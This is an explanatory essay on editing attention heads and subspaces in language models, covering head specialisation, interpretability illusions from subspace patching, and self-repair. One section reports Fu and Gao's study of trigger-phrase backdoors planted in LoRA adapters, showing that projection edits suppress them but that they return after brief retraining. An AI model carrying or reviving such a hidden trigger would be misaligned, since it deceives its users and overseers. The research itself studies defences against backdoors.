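Researchers usually study a head on prompts built for one task, so they can miss its other functions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining heads on a broad range of text and applies it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. One early-layer head was already known to help the model track the width of a line. On broad text, it also connected the two tokens of a year (the model splits 1776 into 1 and 776) and the pieces of long words.

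When Luger and colleagues plotted the principal components of the head's output, the three behaviours formed separate clusters. This is close to the ideal case for a subspace edit, because projecting out the line-width directions might leave the other two behaviours intact, while a whole-head gate would weaken all three. However, the researchers treat the clusters as a starting point for further tests and didn't try removing any of them.

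A second head is much less suited to a narrow edit. Earlier work found that it selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but in broad text, none of the examples that activated it most was a multiple-choice question. It seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, including in sentiment classification and dialogue. Its activations formed one continuous cloud, and the researchers' best guess is that the head does a single job that needs many directions. If so, no small subspace contains only the multiple-choice part, and either edit would disturb its copying in general. Editing such a head could also lower a model's score on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU without removing any knowledge.

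Near-perfect results on narrow prompts can be misleading about what a head does in general. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one of them was foreign. In 98% of them, a third head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. But many of the ordinary text examples where this head was most active didn't clearly fit the pattern, and some didn't involve places at all.

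A single job can also involve several heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines transformers trained on artificial sequences that depend on several independent hidden factors. The models represented these factors in perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream, but the heads didn't always separate them as neatly. Some heads handled one factor alone, some shared a factor with other heads, and some contributed to several factors. This is possible because only the sum of the heads' contributions has to be right.

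Projection and gating can both strengthen the signal they are meant to remove when one head partly cancels another. Suppose two heads write 5 and −3 along some direction, so that later layers receive a total of 2. Projecting the direction out of the second head raises the total to 5, as does setting that head's gate to 0. A gate of 0.5 raises it to 3.5. The projection preserves whatever the second head writes for other factors along perpendicular directions, while a whole-head gate weakens that too.

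It isn't clear how often this happens in real language models. Luger and colleagues suspect that some attention functions are spread over several heads, but they know of no confirmed example. Bushnaq and colleagues found weight pieces that span several heads, but they acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because a piece can have weights in a head without doing anything important there. The pieces they checked also came from the query and key matrices, so they don't show how heads divide up their outputs.

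*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) offers some evidence that attention heads are more specialised than MLPs. It compares circuits, which are sets of components that account for a model's performance on a task. The components shared by different tasks were mostly MLP blocks, while heads appeared mainly in the parts specific to one task. Editing heads may therefore affect other abilities less than editing MLPs. But each MLP block is a layer's entire MLP, while a head is only part of a layer's attention, so one would expect more tasks to share the MLP blocks anyway.

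### Directions that work for the wrong reason

A direction can control a behaviour on test prompts even though the model doesn't normally use it for that behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with subspace patching, which replaces an activation's component along a direction on one prompt with the component from another prompt.

Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three channels, $(x, 0, x)$, and adds twice channel 2 to channel 3, so the output equals the input. Channel 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Channel 2 could affect the output, but it is always zero. The misleading direction mixes channels 1 and 2 equally. The table shows what happens for an input of 1. The last three rows show the results of projecting out and gating in the same network.

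| Edit | Channels | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Patch the mixed direction, using an input of 5 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Project out the mixed direction | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |
| Halve channels 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Halve all three channels | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The patch works perfectly without changing channel 3, which carries the signal in the unedited network. It uses the variation in channel 1 to switch on channel 2. Projecting the direction out also switches on channel 2, which then cancels the real signal. A gate can't switch on channel 2, because the channel is at zero and multiplying zero by any factor gives zero.

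Subspace edits are more likely than gates to switch on an unused direction. A channel gate can still do so if its factors are unequal and the direction mixes several channels. A whole-head gate can't, because it changes only the length of the head's output vector.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. On indirect-object sentences, they trained a direction in one MLP layer to control which of the two names the model treats as coming first. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, even though patching the whole layer slightly increased it. They then removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix discards, and the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with reductions of 140.7% before and 127.5% after. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

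The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so it must discard at least 2,304 dimensions, whereas a head's block of $W_O$ maps 64 numbers to 768 and can preserve all 64 dimensions. The same effect is therefore less likely inside a single head, although a head can have directions that $W_O$ barely transmits or that later layers don't use.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that it follows from ordinary geometry and that the test also rejects good directions. In the toy network, part of channel 3's direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. With that part removed, patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so channel 3 fails the test even though it carries the signal.

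They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the MLP directions changed at most 4.2% of the model's predictions. In their own work on another model, comparable patches succeeded about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the odds substantially can matter even if it rarely changes the prediction alone.

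The reply shows that the test can't identify bad directions by itself. But whatever one calls the problem, an edit that puts a model into a state it doesn't normally enter may affect other text in ways the original prompts don't reveal. One warning sign is that removing a direction changes the behaviour much more than removing the whole head does, although this can also happen when parts of the head's output cancel each other out.

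Choosing the right head can be just as difficult. Researchers often assign a role to a head when removing it harms a behaviour, a linear probe can read the relevant information from it, and restoring its activation repairs the behaviour. Quirke (2026), in *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, tested heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on five kinds of computation. When Quirke copied activations from heads that passed all three checks into a different prompt, the computation routinely failed to transfer. This equally weakens the case for gating a head and for projecting something out of it.

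### Suppressed behaviour that returns

An edit can stop a behaviour without removing most of what produces it. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger phrase. They planted the backdoors in LoRA adapters (sets of weight changes) and edited the adapters in both attention and MLP layers, so their results are not about single heads.

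Projecting one direction out of each adapter module in Qwen2.5-0.5B reduced a backdoor's success rate from 60.4% to 0.0%. When the edited model was then trained on five examples of the backdoor, the rate rose to 100% after one pass through them. A clean model given the same training was still at 0%, so the edited model still contained much of the mechanism. After two passes, the clean model had learned the backdoor too.

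Removing more directions, from both the input and output sides of the adapters, prevented the quick return.

| Directions removed from each side | Trigger signal remaining (%) | Backdoor success after one pass (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 28.4 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 22.7 | 41.7 |
| 6 | 12.4 | 0.0 |

Removing six directions raised perplexity only from 23.6 to 24.1, but it shrank the adapters' output matrices by two thirds, which could also erase skills the adapters were meant to teach. Fu and Gao tested a harmless adapter that had taught the model to answer briefly. When they projected a single direction out of each module, the average answer grew from 56 characters to 119, most of the way back to the original model's 141.

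The same paper compares projecting out a direction with closing channels, after both had reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero. Each adapter module had eight internal channels. Closing one left a success rate of 28.7% or 49.2%, depending on how the researchers chose it, so they had to close two or four. Perplexity after closing them was 26.9 or 26.5, compared with 23.3 after projecting out one direction.

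The order reversed on an adapter that also taught a fixed answer format. The format and the backdoor were closely linked inside this adapter, and projecting out lowered correct formatting from 100% to 86%. Closing four channels left correct formatting at 94% and gave slightly lower perplexity. The formatting difference, four answers out of 50, isn't statistically significant. Neither operation did consistently less damage, and the backdoor returned quickly after both. Fu and Gao also chose how many channels to close by testing on the trigger, which engineers can't do if they don't know the trigger.

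Projecting out a subspace in only some layers could make the backdoor worse. When Fu and Gao edited only the first eight layers, the backdoor's success rate rose from 60.4% to 70.8%, and editing only the middle eight raised it to 66.7%. The rate of malicious responses to clean prompts also rose, from 8.3% to 66.7%. The researchers attribute this to the disruption of earlier layers, which weakened normal instruction following and let the memorised response take over. Editing the wrong heads could have a similar effect if those heads support a behaviour that competes with the unwanted one.

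Some recovery happens without any training. In self-repair, components in later layers change their output when an earlier component stops contributing. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the correct word. If an engineer removes the head and a backup head then adds 2 more than usual, the score falls by only 1, so the test makes the first head look less important than it is. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues, who demonstrated self-repair in 2023 after removing whole components, and note that backups might also respond to a change in one subspace.

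Self-repair can protect a useful ability, but it can also restore an unwanted behaviour. An engineer may then edit more heads or make the edits stronger, which puts other abilities at greater risk. Neither subspace edits nor soft gating avoids this problem, and these sources don't show which one triggers more self-repair.

### Half the strength, but not half the effect

Ernst and colleagues used gradients to predict which individual channels in Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) would most help English-to-French translation, then varied the amount added to some of the top 16. Changing some of these channels made the correct word less likely, and the effect didn't grow in proportion to the amount added. When they changed two channels in different layers together, the best result came from changing them by different amounts.

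Another experiment compared using one common strength for 64 channels with tuning each strength individually. On six tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital, tuning raised average accuracy from 66% to 89% in Llama 3.2 and from 53% to 87% in Qwen 3. Tuning could also replace some of the selected channels, so not all of the gain came from the strengths.

These experiments add fixed amounts, while a gate multiplies, but the results are still relevant to a gate of 0.5 because applying it to a channel with a value of 4 is the same as subtracting 2. A similar nonlinearity could help explain why halving the outputs of jailbreak heads had such weak effects in Gautam and colleagues' experiments.

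Fu and Gao's data on one model, Spark-X2.6-4B, show a nonlinear response to scaling. Projecting out a single direction left the backdoor's success rate on its original trigger at 100%, apparently because the backdoor was spread over all eight channels of each adapter module. Fu and Gao then multiplied the adapters' output matrices by a common factor, which has the same effect as a soft gate on each entire module.

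| Factor | Backdoor success (%) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.7 | 91.7 |
| 0.5 | 25.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 |

Lowering the factor from 1.0 to 0.7 removed about 8 points, and lowering it further to 0.5 removed another 67. The uniform gate worked here and the narrow projection did not, but the gate worked only at a strength that weakened everything the adapter had learned.

A partial gate is therefore useful only if it removes the unwanted behaviour at a strength that does little harm to other abilities. It is equally uncertain whether partly projecting out a subspace can do this, since both edits pass a reduced signal to the same nonlinear layers.

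The variation between channels is also a reason to avoid the single factor that whole-head gates and basic subspace edits use. Separate factors for each channel or direction would allow finer control but need more data to tune. Edits in different layers can interact, so two gates that each seem harmless alone may do damage together.
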